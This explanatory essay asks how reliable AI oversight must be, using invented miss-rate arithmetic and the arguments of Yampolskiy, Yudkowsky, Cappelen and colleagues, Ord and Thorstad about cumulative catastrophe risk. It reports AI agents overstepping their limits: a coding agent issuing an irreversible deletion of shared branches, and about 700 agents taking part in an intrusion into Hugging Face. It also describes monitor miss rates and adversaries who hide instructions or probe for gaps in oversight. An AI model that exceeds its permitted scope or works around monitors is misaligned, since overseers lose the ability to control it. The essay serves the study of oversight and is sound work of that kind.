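# Does AI oversight have to be near-perfect to be safe, and can it be?

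## What counts as success or failure in AI oversight?

AI oversight is the monitoring, review and intervention meant to stop AI systems from doing serious harm. It ranges from software that screens each action a system takes to an engineer with the authority to shut the system down. It matters most for AI agents, because they can make mistakes that a chatbot can't, such as deleting a database. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines agents as AI systems with tools that let them act, for instance by running code, calling outside services or sending messages to other agents.

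Researchers disagree about how reliable oversight has to be, partly because they count different things as failures. Some argue that with powerful enough AI a single failure could be irreversible, so oversight would have to work every time for as long as such systems exist. Others say it depends on how often danger arises, how many safeguards must fail together, and whether people can undo the damage.

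### The parts of oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed to reduce risk. They judge its effectiveness by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. Oversight can be immediate, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, or slower, as when a system designer notices accuracy drifting over many scans and retrains the system. Most of the safety debate requires a broader definition, which also includes software that blocks an action with no person involved at that moment.

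Inside an AI company, these activities form a system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a typical one from public documents. Software logs what the company's coding agents do and flags suspicious sessions, and people read a minority of those in depth. Engineers review agent-written code before it enters the codebase and approve commands that are not on a permitted list. Access controls and sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) limit what an agent can reach. Someone must also have the power to pause or restrict an AI system, though Carlucci and colleagues found no one named in the public record as holding it.

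Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a program. Programmers keep some branches on their own machines and others on a server the whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has a second AI model examine risky commands before they run. It blocks this one because the request was vague and the deletion was destructive and irreversible. The agent then looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the software stops the agent and refers the matter to a person.

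Asking a person to approve every command is simpler but works badly. Casper and Mindermann write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) that people cannot approve each action when agents carry out long chains of them, and recommend focusing human decisions on risky, sensitive or irreversible steps. Frequent prompts also tire reviewers. Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, but the company suspects that many users approve them without reading.

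### From attempt to catastrophe

A *dangerous attempt* is an action or course of action, by an AI system or by a person using one, that could lead to serious harm if nothing stops it. The command to delete the shared branches is a minor example. If the check lets the command run, oversight has *missed* the attempt. *Harm* follows only if somebody loses something because of the deletion. If a colleague still has a copy, the team loses an hour restoring the branches. *Catastrophe* means irreversible harm on a very large scale, far beyond the loss of a few branches.

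Severity and irreversibility can come apart. When Anthropic graded harm in a set of flagged sessions, it gave 0 to a fully reversible act such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 to deleting rows from a live database and 10 to company-wide, irreversible harm such as leaking all of a firm's source code. Even the top of that scale is one company's loss. At the other end, plenty of irreversible acts are trivial. In a sample of 998,481 agent actions, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, and its example was an email to a customer. (Claude, the company's own AI model, made those ratings, and it saw each action in isolation.)

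Timing also decides whether an attempt counts as stopped. OpenAI reports that it monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic and that the review comes about 30 minutes later, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*. The 99.9% is the share of traffic that the monitor reads, and it doesn't measure how many dangerous attempts the monitor would recognise. A command can easily finish within half an hour, and an attempt that the monitor recognises only after the damage is a miss. The late alarm may still help a great deal, because it can let people contain the harm before it grows.

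### Ninety-nine per cent of what?

The *miss rate* is the share of dangerous attempts that oversight fails to stop, and the *success rate* is one minus the miss rate. A claim that oversight is "99% reliable" may refer to this success rate or to another measure, such as the share of all actions judged correctly. If one action in a million is a dangerous attempt, a monitor that approves everything judges 99.9999% of actions correctly but stops no dangerous attempts.

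Figures per deployment or per year have a different weakness, because they depend on how many dangerous attempts occur. The *annual risk* is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year if none has happened before. If 99% of years under oversight pass without a catastrophe, the annual risk is 1%. Oversight that stops 99% of dangerous attempts could leave an annual risk far above or below 1%.

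Even the miss rate per dangerous attempt depends on which attempts are tested. Anthropic found that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to smuggle data out. In a later experiment, Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. The testers caught 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode caught 937 (89%). On attacks that an outside firm had designed to get through, auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements, but Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. Anthropic sells the product it tested. The software also changed between tests, so the results don't show a trend. More importantly, tests involving wrongly deleted or leaked files give only indirect evidence about attempts that could cause a catastrophe.

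### The three factors

The quantities fit together in one formula:

**expected catastrophes per year = dangerous attempts per year × miss rate × share of misses that become catastrophes**

The number of catastrophes from missed attempts is the number of attempts, multiplied by the fraction that gets past oversight, multiplied by the fraction of those misses that ends in catastrophe. These factors need not be independent, provided that the last one is measured among misses rather than all attempts. This matters if the attempts that get through are more dangerous than average, as they might well be when somebody skilful is behind them.

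Banks have long used a similar formula for loans, multiplying the probability that a borrower defaults by the loss given default and the exposure at default. Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve researchers, adapt it to AI agents in a preliminary paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). They multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", meaning how far the harm reaches. The result is an average amount of harm, whereas the formula above counts only irreversible events. Nagaraj and Lee also treat irreversible harm separately, and prove that detection cannot contain it, assuming that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. That assumption does not hold when a check examines a command before it runs and recognises the danger.

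### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and they serve only to make the arithmetic visible.

- Agents take one million actions a day, or 365 million a year.
- One action in a million is a dangerous attempt, which makes 365 attempts a year.
- Oversight misses 1% of these, which makes 3.65 misses a year.
- One miss in 1,000 becomes a catastrophe, which makes 0.00365 expected catastrophes a year, or about 1 in 274.

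The expected number of catastrophes per year is an average rather than a probability, but the two are nearly equal when the number is this small. If catastrophes occur independently and at a constant rate, the annual risk is 1 − e^(−0.00365), or about 0.00364. The chance of at least one catastrophe grows with each year that the risk continues.

The same hypothetical oversight scores very differently depending on the unit used. The yearly figures in the table again assume that events are independent, and the row on companies also assumes that 100 companies share the agents equally.

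| Unit | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One action | No miss on that action | 99.999999% |
| One dangerous attempt | Oversight stops it | 99% |
| One company, one year | No miss at that company | about 96.4% |
| All agents, one year | No miss anywhere | about 2.6% |
| All agents, one year | No catastrophe | about 99.6% |

Because the factors multiply, a tenfold change in any of them changes the result tenfold. If one action in 100,000 is a dangerous attempt, the expected number of catastrophes rises to 0.0365 a year, about 1 in 27, and the same happens if one miss in 100 becomes a catastrophe. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1% instead lowers the expected number to 0.000365, about 1 in 2,740. If a developer cuts its miss rate tenfold while its agents' traffic grows tenfold, the expected number stays the same.

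The formula can also give the success rate needed to achieve a tolerable risk. This example uses a tolerable risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, another invented figure, and the same 365 dangerous attempts.

| Share of misses that become catastrophes | Highest tolerable miss rate | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1 in 3.65 million | 99.99997% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 3,650 | 99.97% |
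| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 36 | 97.3% |

So there is no single success rate that oversight must reach. People who accept the same level of risk may disagree about whether oversight must be near-perfect or 97% is enough, only because they expect different things to happen after a miss.

Real values for the three factors are hard to find. Carlucci and colleagues point out that catastrophic loss of control has never happened, so there is no historical rate to use, and that there is no established method for breaking the path to it into steps and assigning them probabilities. Lesser incidents are only of limited help. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examines public reports of agents that went beyond their permitted scope. In the largest case, about 700 agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But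 the reports omit how many out-of-scope attempts came earlier and how many the safeguards blocked, so nobody can calculate a miss rate from them. This is a serious gap for any developer that wants to write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### False alarms, layers and adversaries

Oversight can also err by stopping harmless work. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions that oversight flags as dangerous, and it tends to rise as the miss rate falls. Anthropic measured a rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions. At that rate, the example's million actions a day would produce about 4,000 false alarms for every dangerous attempt. Auto mode's first stage is a faster filter that flags actions more readily. Used alone, it missed only 6.6% of the real oversteps but flagged 8.5% of harmless actions.

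Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. *Defence in depth* means using several safeguards, or *layers*, each able to stop a dangerous attempt by itself, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes it as a way to limit the impact of individual safeguard failures. With several layers, the miss rate in the formula is the share of attempts that gets past all of them. That share is larger when the layers are prone to *common-cause failure*, in which several fail at once for the same reason. For example, two monitors that run on the same AI model may share a blind spot and miss the same attempt.

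Finally, oversight can miss both accidents and deliberate attempts to get past it. An agent that deletes the wrong branches because it is overzealous, or because it mistakes a shared resource for its own, is not trying to get past the check. An *adversary* is a person or AI system that looks for cases in which oversight fails, such as an attacker who hides instructions in a web page for the agent to read, or an agent that pursues a goal of its own. Adversaries can pick the weakest spot and try again after each block, so the miss rate measured on accidents may be far lower than the miss rate against adversaries.

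## Why do some researchers say that oversight must never fail?

The formula for expected catastrophes allows some misses, as long as they are rare or seldom do great damage. Some researchers argue that this would not hold for AI far more capable than people, because a single miss could be final and no safeguard works forever. A few conclude that nobody should build such AI.

### From cybersecurity to a "perpetual safety machine"

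Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued for a decade that oversight must never fail. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) compare AI failures with cybersecurity failures. When a cybersecurity system fails, people lose money or privacy, and occasionally someone dies, but the defenders can repair the system. Failures of narrow AI, built for one kind of task, are about as serious. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to work across many domains as a person can, and superintelligence would outperform people in all of them. A single failure of a superintelligent system could destroy humanity, leaving nobody to learn from it or try again. AI safety therefore has to aim for no successful attacks at all, whereas cybersecurity aims to reduce their number.

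The paper then argues that nobody can achieve this. Its "Fundamental Theorem of Security" states that every security system will eventually fail. The evidence is a timeline of AI failures from 1959 to 2016 and a long list of safeguards that people have beaten, including locks, bank vaults, passwords and maximum-security prisons.

Despite its name, the theorem has no proof. It generalises from examples, and they support a weaker claim than its wording suggests. Burglars have picked locks, but many individual locks are never picked. An engineer needs to know how likely a particular safeguard is to fail while people depend on it. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker advise anyone whose system has not yet failed to "just wait longer", so no record of success, however long, could count against the theorem.

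Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that people can fully verify a simple program, such as one that plays noughts and crosses, and that research can make advanced AI safer. But where extinction is possible, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety". That claim seems to conflict with the formula, in which every cut in the miss rate lowers the expected number of catastrophes, even if nobody can bring the rate to zero.

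In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from 2024, Fridman asked how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy civilisation within a hundred years. Yampolskiy replied that controlling it was like building a "perpetual safety machine", by analogy with a perpetual motion machine, which would run for ever without a source of energy. He said developers might keep the next few models safe, but later ones would go on learning, modifying themselves and dealing with malicious people, and an attacker needs only one opening. He described the task as writing the most complex software ever with no bugs on the first try, and then having none for a century or more. *Designing for perpetual control*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, opens with another of his remarks from 2024. In it he contrasts fixed software with AI that keeps rewriting itself, so that somebody would have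 to guarantee that each new version was as safe as the last.

Yampolskiy repeated the argument on 1 September 2026 in an interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, now calling it an "impossibility result". When the host mentioned his widely reported estimate that AI has a more than 99% chance of causing human extinction, he explained that the figure expresses his view that a controlled superintelligence is impossible, just as he would put the odds of building a perpetual motion machine at zero. He did not mean it as a measurement in which each extra nine is significant.

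His remedy has changed more than his argument. In 2016 he and his co-author saw no conceivable way to enforce a rule against ever building AGI, because cheaper hardware would let small teams build it. By 2026 he was calling for a permanent ban on general superintelligence, with the United States and China pressing the leading companies to stop together. He considers a pause insufficient, but he would allow work on narrow systems to continue, such as a model that only predicts how proteins fold.

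### The argument in five steps

Without the machine metaphor, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. A capable enough AI system could cause a catastrophe.
2. One failure of oversight would be enough.
3. Every safeguard has some chance of failing.
4. Exposure has no end, because once such AI exists, somebody will always be running it.
5. So a catastrophe is certain sooner or later.

The first two steps explain why oversight must not fail, and the next two explain why it will. Someone might accept the first two, agreeing that one failure would be fatal, and still think that good engineering or a limited period of danger makes the risk worth taking. Yampolskiy's ban follows only for people who also believe that failure is inevitable, or that the risk is too high even if failure is avoidable.

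The argument must also use "failure" in the same sense throughout. When a burglar picks a lock, one safeguard has failed, but an alarm or a neighbour may still stop him. The second step says that one failure is enough for catastrophe, which is true only if everything else that could have stopped the AI system or limited the damage fails too. Many safeguards have failed in the past, but AI has never caused a catastrophe. The examples that make the third step look obvious are therefore weak evidence for this kind of failure.

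### One critical test or an endless series

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, makes a related claim that people easily confuse with Yampolskiy's. His claim is about alignment, which concerns what an AI system aims to do, rather than oversight, which concerns whether anyone can stop it. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), he argues that researchers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time a system operates at a level where it would kill everyone if it were misaligned. Researchers can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but they cannot correct a fatal mistake afterwards. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, develop the idea in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They stress that engineers can test and repair AI only until it can overpower humanity,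 after which their methods have to work under conditions they could not test.

An endless series of tests requires a far lower risk per test than a one-time test does, even though a single failure is final in both arguments. If humanity has a 90% chance of passing a single test, and success removes the danger, the total risk is 10% however long humanity lasts. If it faces the same 10% risk every year, the chance of catastrophe reaches about 65% within ten years and more than 99.99% within a hundred.

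Yudkowsky would settle for much less than near-perfection. In "AGI Ruin" he writes that he would accept a powerful AI that completed some decisive engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people, but he thinks current methods fall short even of that. He considers the problem solvable in principle. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying that he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances of eventually solving it, given 200 years and no penalty for failing. He worries that humanity won't get to try again if it fails. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined when a try would really be critical, which depends partly on how much power people have let AI systems acquire.

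Yampolskiy's remark about software with no bugs on the first try, and none for a century afterwards, combines the two tests. Evidence about one may not settle the other. A superintelligence that reliably wanted to protect people might end the danger permanently, and then only the first test would matter. But if companies keep releasing new systems whose goals nobody can verify, each release could be another test.

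### How reliable would oversight have to be in *AI Survival Stories*?

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a more cautious case against relying on oversight. They describe four ways humanity could survive. Scientists may never manage to build extremely powerful AI, or governments may ban it. If somebody does build it, its goals may give it no reason to destroy humanity. The fourth way is oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable any AI system that plans to destroy humanity.

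Any one of the four is enough for humanity to survive, so the paper does not claim that survival requires near-perfect oversight. Survival depends on oversight only if the other three fail. Oversight is then very hard, because AI is already extremely powerful and hostile.

The paper gives no success rate for this test. It refers to "perfect safety" in some places and a "near-perfect" reduction of risk in others. The preprint of *AI Survival Stories* also describes a risk low enough for humanity to survive many thousands of years. Perfect safety means no risk at all, while the other two standards allow some. The time frame is a few thousand years, though the philosophers say their challenges could also apply to shorter periods.

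A calculation shows roughly what such a standard might require. Suppose people want a 90% chance of surviving for 3,000 years, and the annual risk stays constant. (Both figures are illustrative.) The annual risk could then be no higher than about 1 in 28,500. With the 365 dangerous attempts a year of the earlier invented example, the highest tolerable miss rate depends on what follows a miss:

| Share of misses that become catastrophes | Highest tolerable miss rate | Success rate needed |
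|---|---|---|
| All of them | about 1 in 10 million | 99.99999% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 100 | 99% |

None of these figures is 100%, even for survival over thousands of years.

Cappelen and colleagues give several reasons for doubting that oversight could be good enough. The first, which they call "Bottlenecking", is that almost every safety measure depends at some point on something fallible. A person who has to approve an AI system's use of a weapon may overlook the danger, and a shutdown switch may not work. Regulators can also fail, as can the programmers who write monitoring code and AI lie detectors, which search a model's internal workings for signs that it does not believe what it is saying.

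Fallible parts matter more because of what some researchers call the "Perfection Barrier". Small risks accumulate over thousands of years and across many AI systems in different places. AI also becomes more powerful over that time, and safeguards that worked on older systems may not work on newer ones.

They add that this argument holds only if the risks are not perfectly correlated. If one hidden fact, such as whether a shutdown method works on every possible AI system, decided the result every year, then surviving the first year would mean surviving every later year, and the endless series would amount to a single test like Yudkowsky's. Real risks probably lie somewhere between this extreme and full independence.

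Using AI to improve oversight could help safety advance along with capability, but Cappelen and colleagues expect the balance between the two to fluctuate. They argue that even if safety is ahead most of the time, a new capability will sometimes arrive before the safeguards for it, and enough of these dangerous periods would make destruction likely. That is true, but the total risk depends on how often these periods occur and how dangerous each one is, and they estimate neither.

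They also doubt that a safe situation would last. They argue that developers' incentives lead them to treat a safe system as a reason to build a more powerful one, and that developers may give up a little control for a lot of power. They word this cautiously, writing that no safe equilibrium is "obvious". Developers can also hold back. In The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy says that at least two leading AI companies had recently paused their most advanced work for a couple of weeks, though that is very short compared with thousands of years.

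Cappelen and colleagues think it is unlikely, but possible, that humanity would survive through oversight. To illustrate their method, they imagine several people who give oversight between a 10% and a 90% chance of working if everything else has failed. Someone who gives each of the four routes to survival a 50% chance arrives at a 6.25% risk of destruction. Cappelen and colleagues reject the 90% view as too optimistic and think a total risk of at least 5% is hard to avoid. That is alarming, but Yampolskiy goes much further and claims that controlling superintelligence is impossible.

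### Could delaying failure make it worse?

If failure is certain, better oversight only postpones it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, ask whether postponing it does any good. They imagine a rock climber who is sure to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip. If she falls now, she will break a few bones. With chalk she will climb higher and may die when she falls, so a friend who knows this should refuse her the chalk.

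The argument about AI has the same structure. The first premise is that a safety failure, which the philosophers define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is sure to occur. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse they expect the result to be. Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI will probably be more powerful by then. The conclusion is that people shouldn't try to make AI safer, since they shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

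Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present this argument as a puzzle and challenge the reader to say which premise is false. They do not oppose safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't cause surgeons to use ever more dangerous instruments.

They consider three families of replies:

- **Optimism:** Safety may improve faster than danger grows, so that failure is not certain. They answer that safety demands precision whereas destruction does not, and that fallible people and devices limit how reliable any safeguard can become.
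- **Mitigation:** People can limit the damage, as a net would under the climber. They answer that these measures depend on the same fallible people and devices, and that nothing brings back the dead. But they concede that handles fixed to the rock would both help her climb and let her break her fall. With handles she might be better off even if she fell from higher up.
- **Holism:** The first failure is not all that matters. People may learn from it, the benefits of AI may outweigh the harm, or a catastrophe may be coming anyway, in which case it still makes sense to save lives along the way.

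The best objection, which belongs to the last group, is that safeguards should be judged by the total harm, not by the size of the first disaster. The philosophers themselves describe a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If someone can save only the village, the first successful attack will be on the town and so will be much larger, but saving the village is still plainly right. A safeguard can likewise make the first AI disaster bigger and still reduce the total harm.

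An early fall protects the climber because it ends her climb, but an early AI disaster protects later generations only if it changes what people do next. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne call it "somewhat naive" to hope that one disaster would end AI development forever, even if safety measures had made that disaster larger. Without those measures the disaster would be milder, so it would be even less likely to end development. If development continues, people suffer the early disaster and remain exposed to the later one.

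They reply that losing the village might lead the town to strengthen its defences. If so, withholding a safeguard makes sense only if the disaster it would have prevented reduces later risk by more than the safeguard does, and by enough to justify the deaths. People can also learn from dangerous attempts that oversight stops. Investigators can study what the AI system tried to do, and the preprint of *AI Survival Stories* suggests that a near-accident might be enough to persuade humanity to ban dangerous research. But Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also imagine a case in which a safeguard saves a city in 2030, nobody reacts, and a more powerful system destroys humanity in 2040. Oversight therefore protects people better if somebody also publishes and acts on what it catches.

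### Does certain failure follow?

If there is some risk of catastrophe every year, catastrophe is certain to happen eventually only if the annual risk does not fall fast enough. If the risk starts at 1% and halves each year, for example, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens stays below 2%. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky says that one way to prove that an AI system with stable goals is impossible would be to show that no such system could keep its cumulative chance of failure low through many rounds of modifying itself. Neither Yampolskiy nor the philosophers show this. Growing capability and sudden advances are good reasons to fear that risk will stay high, while better safeguards and AI-assisted safety research may reduce it. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question.

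The conclusion that oversight must never fail also depends on a single miss being close to a catastrophe. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker treat the safety and control of superintelligence as all or nothing, but present systems don't behave that way. In The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy describes the intrusion into Hugging Face as evidence for his 2012 prediction that AI would escape any confinement. Oversight failed there, but no catastrophe followed.

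In a 2024 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman similarly objected that getting a model to do something unintended is a long way from harming billions of people. Yampolskiy answered that today's failures are small because today's systems can do only limited damage, and that the damage will grow with their capabilities. This is a reasonable warning against taking comfort from past incidents, but it does not show that every failure of a very capable system would do as much damage as the system could. Such a system might also make small mistakes, and people might notice them in time.

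The analogy with perpetual motion proves nothing by itself. Physicists can reject a perpetual motion machine without studying its design because it would violate the laws of thermodynamics, which they have tested independently. No comparable law requires the total risk from AI to keep growing. Mathematicians have proved that no single procedure can correctly check every possible program for harmful behaviour, but engineers can still verify some individual programs, as Yampolskiy's own example of noughts and crosses shows.

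Yampolskiy also reprints a short "theorem" that the global control problem has no solution. The reasoning is that somebody could strip the safeguards from a safe AI, or build an unsafe one independently, and then distribute it widely. This shows that a safe design can't guarantee that everyone will use it. It doesn't establish how likely such a release is, or whether other people could contain it.

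A commenter on *designing for perpetual control* objects that the same reasoning would apply to human society, which also keeps learning and changing without end. Yampolskiy offers a possible answer in The Great Simplification. He says that nobody has ever managed to make people safe, but a group can restrain an individual because people have roughly equal power. This would no longer work against something vastly more intelligent. His answer is plausible, but it depends on the size of the gap in power, not on the risk never ending.

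Yampolskiy's permanent ban faces the same difficulty, because a ban is also a safeguard, and if every safeguard eventually fails, so will the ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that it would have to remain stable for thousands of years. They add in their preprint that none of their examples of societies learning from accidents has shaped a technology for even one thousand years. A supporter of the ban can reply that a single breach might not be fatal, because inspectors could discover an illegal project and shut it down before it produced a superintelligence. But then the ban, too, can survive some failures, provided that people notice them early and can still reverse them.

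## How do small risks add up over years?

A yearly risk that looks tolerable can add up to a large total risk if it lasts long enough. The total depends on the number of years, and even more on whether the yearly risk stays constant, falls or rises.

### Constant risk

Suppose the annual risk is the same number, h, every year. The chance of getting through the first year without a catastrophe is 1 − h. The second year carries the same risk, so the chance of getting through both is (1 − h) × (1 − h), and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − h)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe is whatever remains:

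**risk over n years = 1 − (1 − h)^n**

The multiplication doesn't require the years to be independent, because the annual risk is the probability of a catastrophe given that none has happened before.

In the invented example, the annual risk was about 1 in 274. That comes to a risk of 3.6% over ten years, 31% over a century and 97% over a thousand years. Multiplying 1 in 274 by 100 would give 36% for the century, which is too high because it counts a century twice if a catastrophe would strike in two of its years.

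For any constant yearly risk h above zero, the chance of having avoided catastrophe shrinks toward zero over time, because each year multiplies it by the same number below one. At 1 in 274 a year, that chance drops below 1% after about 1,260 years. At one in a million a year, this takes about 4.6 million years. Catastrophe is eventually certain at both rates, but anyone deciding whether to use an AI system this decade should treat the two rates differently.

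When the annual risk is constant, years without a catastrophe do not make later years safer. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes that constant risk is the only kind with this property. If the annual risk really is 1 in 274, the chance of surviving the next century is 69% today, and it will still be 69% after a century without a catastrophe.

### Working back to the miss rate

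The formula also works in reverse. If people will accept a total risk R over n years, the annual risk can be at most 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n). Holding the risk over a century to 1% requires an annual risk of no more than about 1 in 9,950.

With the example's 365 dangerous attempts a year, oversight could then miss about 3 in 10,000 of them if one miss in 1,000 becomes a catastrophe, but only about 3 in 10 million if every miss does. The table gives the same calculation for other periods.

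| Total risk accepted | Period | Highest annual risk | Highest miss rate if 1 miss in 1,000 is catastrophic | Highest miss rate if every miss is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 years | 1 in 995 | 1 in 360 | 1 in 360,000 |
| 1% | 100 years | 1 in 9,950 | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 3.6 million |
| 1% | 1,000 years | 1 in 99,500 | 1 in 36,000 | 1 in 36 million |
| 10% | 10 years | 1 in 95 | 1 in 35 | 1 in 35,000 |
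| 10% | 100 years | 1 in 950 | 1 in 350 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 years | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 3.5 million |

For oversight to hold ten times longer, its miss rate must be about ten times lower. Oversight that has to hold for only a decade, until something better replaces it, can have a miss rate a hundred times higher than oversight that has to hold for a thousand years. The same formula gives required success rates ranging from about 97% to 99.99999%.

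The table is based on a constant number of dangerous attempts each year. If that number doubled every year, the miss rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001% over ten years to keep the annual risk the same.

### When the risk falls

Catastrophe is not certain, however, if the annual risk falls fast enough. Suppose it is 1% in each year of the first decade and halves every decade after that. The yearly risks add up to 10% in the first decade, 5% in the second and 2.5% in the third, and the total never exceeds 20%, however many decades follow. The chance of survival is about 90% after one decade and 86% after two, and it levels off at about 82%, even though the annual risk never reaches zero.

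In words, long-run survival is possible if the yearly risks have a finite sum. In symbols, if h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on are the annual risks, each below 1, then

**(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)… > 0 exactly when h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite.**

The chance of surviving a year with risk h is 1 − h, which is never more than e^(−h). The chance of surviving every year is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of the yearly risks, which is zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, there is some year after which the remaining risks add up to less than one half. The chance of a catastrophe after that year is then less than one half, and the chance of reaching that year is above zero, so the chance of never having a catastrophe is also above zero.

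*Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a review of the statistics of extreme old age, explains that the probability of survival does not approach zero over time if the accumulated hazard stays finite. This remaining probability is sometimes called the "cure fraction".

A falling annual risk may not prevent eventual catastrophe. If the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit and catastrophe is certain in the end. But the sum grows so slowly that the total risk is about 7% after a thousand years and 13% after a million. For any period that people plan for, the total risk over that period matters much more than what happens in the limit.

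The philosopher Toby Ord applies this reasoning to all threats to humanity's long-term future in his book *The Precipice* (2020). According to *What is existential security*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that quotes the book at length, Ord wants humanity to set a "strict risk budget" for its entire future. If the risk of catastrophe stayed at 1% a century, he calculates, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If humanity instead cut the risk by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, it would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering one. The essay adds that a constant risk could be acceptable if it were tiny and the future had an end. If the last stars died in a trillion years, a risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year would add up to about 1%.

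### When nobody knows the annual risk

In practice, people can only guess the annual risk, h. Suppose h is constant and equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, perhaps because nobody can tell whether a monitoring method has a serious flaw. The chance of surviving a century is 37% in the bad case and 99% in the good case, so the forecast is their average, about 68%.

Averaging the rates before calculating the chance of survival makes the forecast too low. The average rate is 0.505% a year, which gives a 60% chance of survival. The error grows with time. Over a thousand years, the averaged rate gives less than a 1% chance, while the correct forecast is about 45%.

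The averaged rate is misleading because it ignores what we would learn from surviving. After a century without a catastrophe, the probability of the good case would have risen from 50% to about 73%. The best estimate of the annual risk would have fallen from about 0.5% to 0.28%, even though the true risk had not changed. When the true rate is unknown, a good record is therefore some evidence that it is low.

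This calculation limits how confidently anyone can predict catastrophe, but it doesn't reduce the danger. There is still a 50% chance of being in the bad case, where the risk over the century is 63%. Someone who gives even a 20% probability to the path on which risk halves every decade must put the chance of long-run survival at 16% or more, however bleak the other paths are. To claim that catastrophe is certain, they would have to rule out every path on which the risks have a finite sum.

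### Is the danger temporary?

Ord thinks humanity is passing through a limited period of unusually high risk. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. His figure covers every cause, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war, so it can't be used as the annual risk in the formula for AI oversight. If a risk of one in six recurred every century, the chance of surviving a thousand years would be only 16%, so his hope for a long future depends on the risk falling.

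He gives several reasons why the risk could fall. Some work done now, such as building institutions that investigate and manage these threats, also lowers risk in many later centuries. Humanity may also run out of dangerous new technologies to invent, in which case constant effort could steadily reduce the risk.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, challenges this view in *High risk, low reward* (2023), which is mainly about how much good it does to reduce existential risk. If the risk is 20% in every century, people who survive this century face the same danger in the next, and the expected future is worth only four more centuries like this one. At 0.1% a century, it is worth nearly a thousand. So anyone who believes both that the risk is high and that reducing it is overwhelmingly important needs what Thorstad calls the "time of perils hypothesis". This hypothesis, named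 after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's, is that risk is high now but will drop to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries.

The dangerous period would have to be short, and the risk afterwards very low. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% risk of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces that risk every day for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving, and the second has practically no chance. By the same arithmetic, a 20% risk per century for twenty centuries leaves about a 1% chance of reaching safety.

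Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a drop too weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad says they don't explain how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. In one version he considers, nations unite and act for humanity as a whole. A country with 5% of the world's people already bears a twentieth of the danger, so unity could make safety at most twenty times more important to its government. That is a large change, but much less than the hypothesis requires. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total risk from natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 per century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop a superintelligent machine that controlled the Earth.

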